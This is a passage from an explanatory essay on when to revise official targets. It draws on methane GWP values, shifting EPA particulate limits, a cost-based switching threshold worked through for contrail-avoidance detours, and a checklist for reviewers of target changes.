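Whenever the version changes, people can choose the one that suits them. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* explains that the sixth report has three values for methane. The value of 29.8 includes the CO2 that fossil methane eventually turns into, while 27.0 is for users who count that carbon elsewhere. A gas company that used 27.0 without counting the carbon elsewhere would report 9% less warming from the same leaks.

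Politics can also move a target back and forth. In December 2020 the EPA kept the annual limit for fine particles in air at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. It lowered the limit to 9 in February 2024 under a new president, then asked a court to strike down the lower limit in November 2025 under another. New studies explain part of this, but the changes of government clearly mattered. Requiring the same standard of evidence for loosening a target as for tightening it would make it harder to present such reversals as scientific.

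### A threshold for switching

An owner can balance these risks by switching only when

expected gain per decision × decisions before the next review > cost of changing

Take the weaker contrail from earlier, whose detour costs $260 and avoids $315 of warming at an efficacy of 0.37 or $179 at 0.21. A planner that assumes 0.37 reroutes these flights. If 0.21 is right, each detour loses $81, and if 0.37 is right, it gains $55. With a probability *p* on 0.21, stopping the detours gains an average of

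81p − 55(1 − p) = 136p − 55 dollars per flight

If changing the target cost nothing, the owner should stop the detours once *p* is above about 40%. If testing, training and restating old reports cost $200,000, and 6,000 such flights will take place before the next review, the change costs about $33 per flight and the threshold rises to 65%. With 60,000 flights, the threshold would be 43%.

Switching back has the same cost, so once the detours have stopped, the owner should resume them only if *p* falls below about 16%. Between 16% and 65%, the planner keeps its current target, so a single new paper rarely reverses the choice. In 1989 the economist Avinash Dixit showed that businesses facing an uncertain future should often wait longer than this kind of calculation suggests, because waiting may save them from paying to switch twice.

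An owner who dislikes change can exaggerate its cost, so somebody without a stake in the old target should check the figures. The calculation should exclude embarrassment and money already spent. The threshold for changing the target should be very low when the old one may be causing serious harm and replacing it costs little. After NICE-SUGAR, for example, a hospital could have changed the preset range in its dosing software for almost nothing.

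For methane, it seems better to change the official factor infrequently. The revisions since 1995 have been small compared with the uncertainty, nearly 200 governments have to coordinate each change, and they can report newer values alongside the official ones in the meantime.

### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can ask for the evidence in the right-hand column. A promise to produce it later doesn't count.

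| Item | Evidence that someone did it |
|---|---|
| Record of purpose and evidence | A dated file stating the outcome people want, the studies and model version behind the target, and which parts are value choices |
| Exact version | The specific entry, such as "27.0, non-fossil methane, sixth report", and a past decision that staff can reproduce from stored inputs |
| Owner | A named person or body, written authority to change the target, and the log of a real or practice change |
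| Expiry date | A date set in the software, and a test in which the fallback started when the date passed |
| Triggers | A list dated before the findings it covers, with findings that would loosen the target as well as tighten it, and a log of what happened after each trigger |
| Changes of concept | For each split, merger or redefinition, a signed decision on how the goal applies to the new categories, with reasons |
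| Parallel running | Results from both targets on the same cases, including how many actions differed |
| Switching threshold | A calculation showing the probabilities, number of decisions and costs, checked by someone with no stake in the old target |
| Past decisions | A list of the decisions affected, the corrections made, and a reason for each group left uncorrected |
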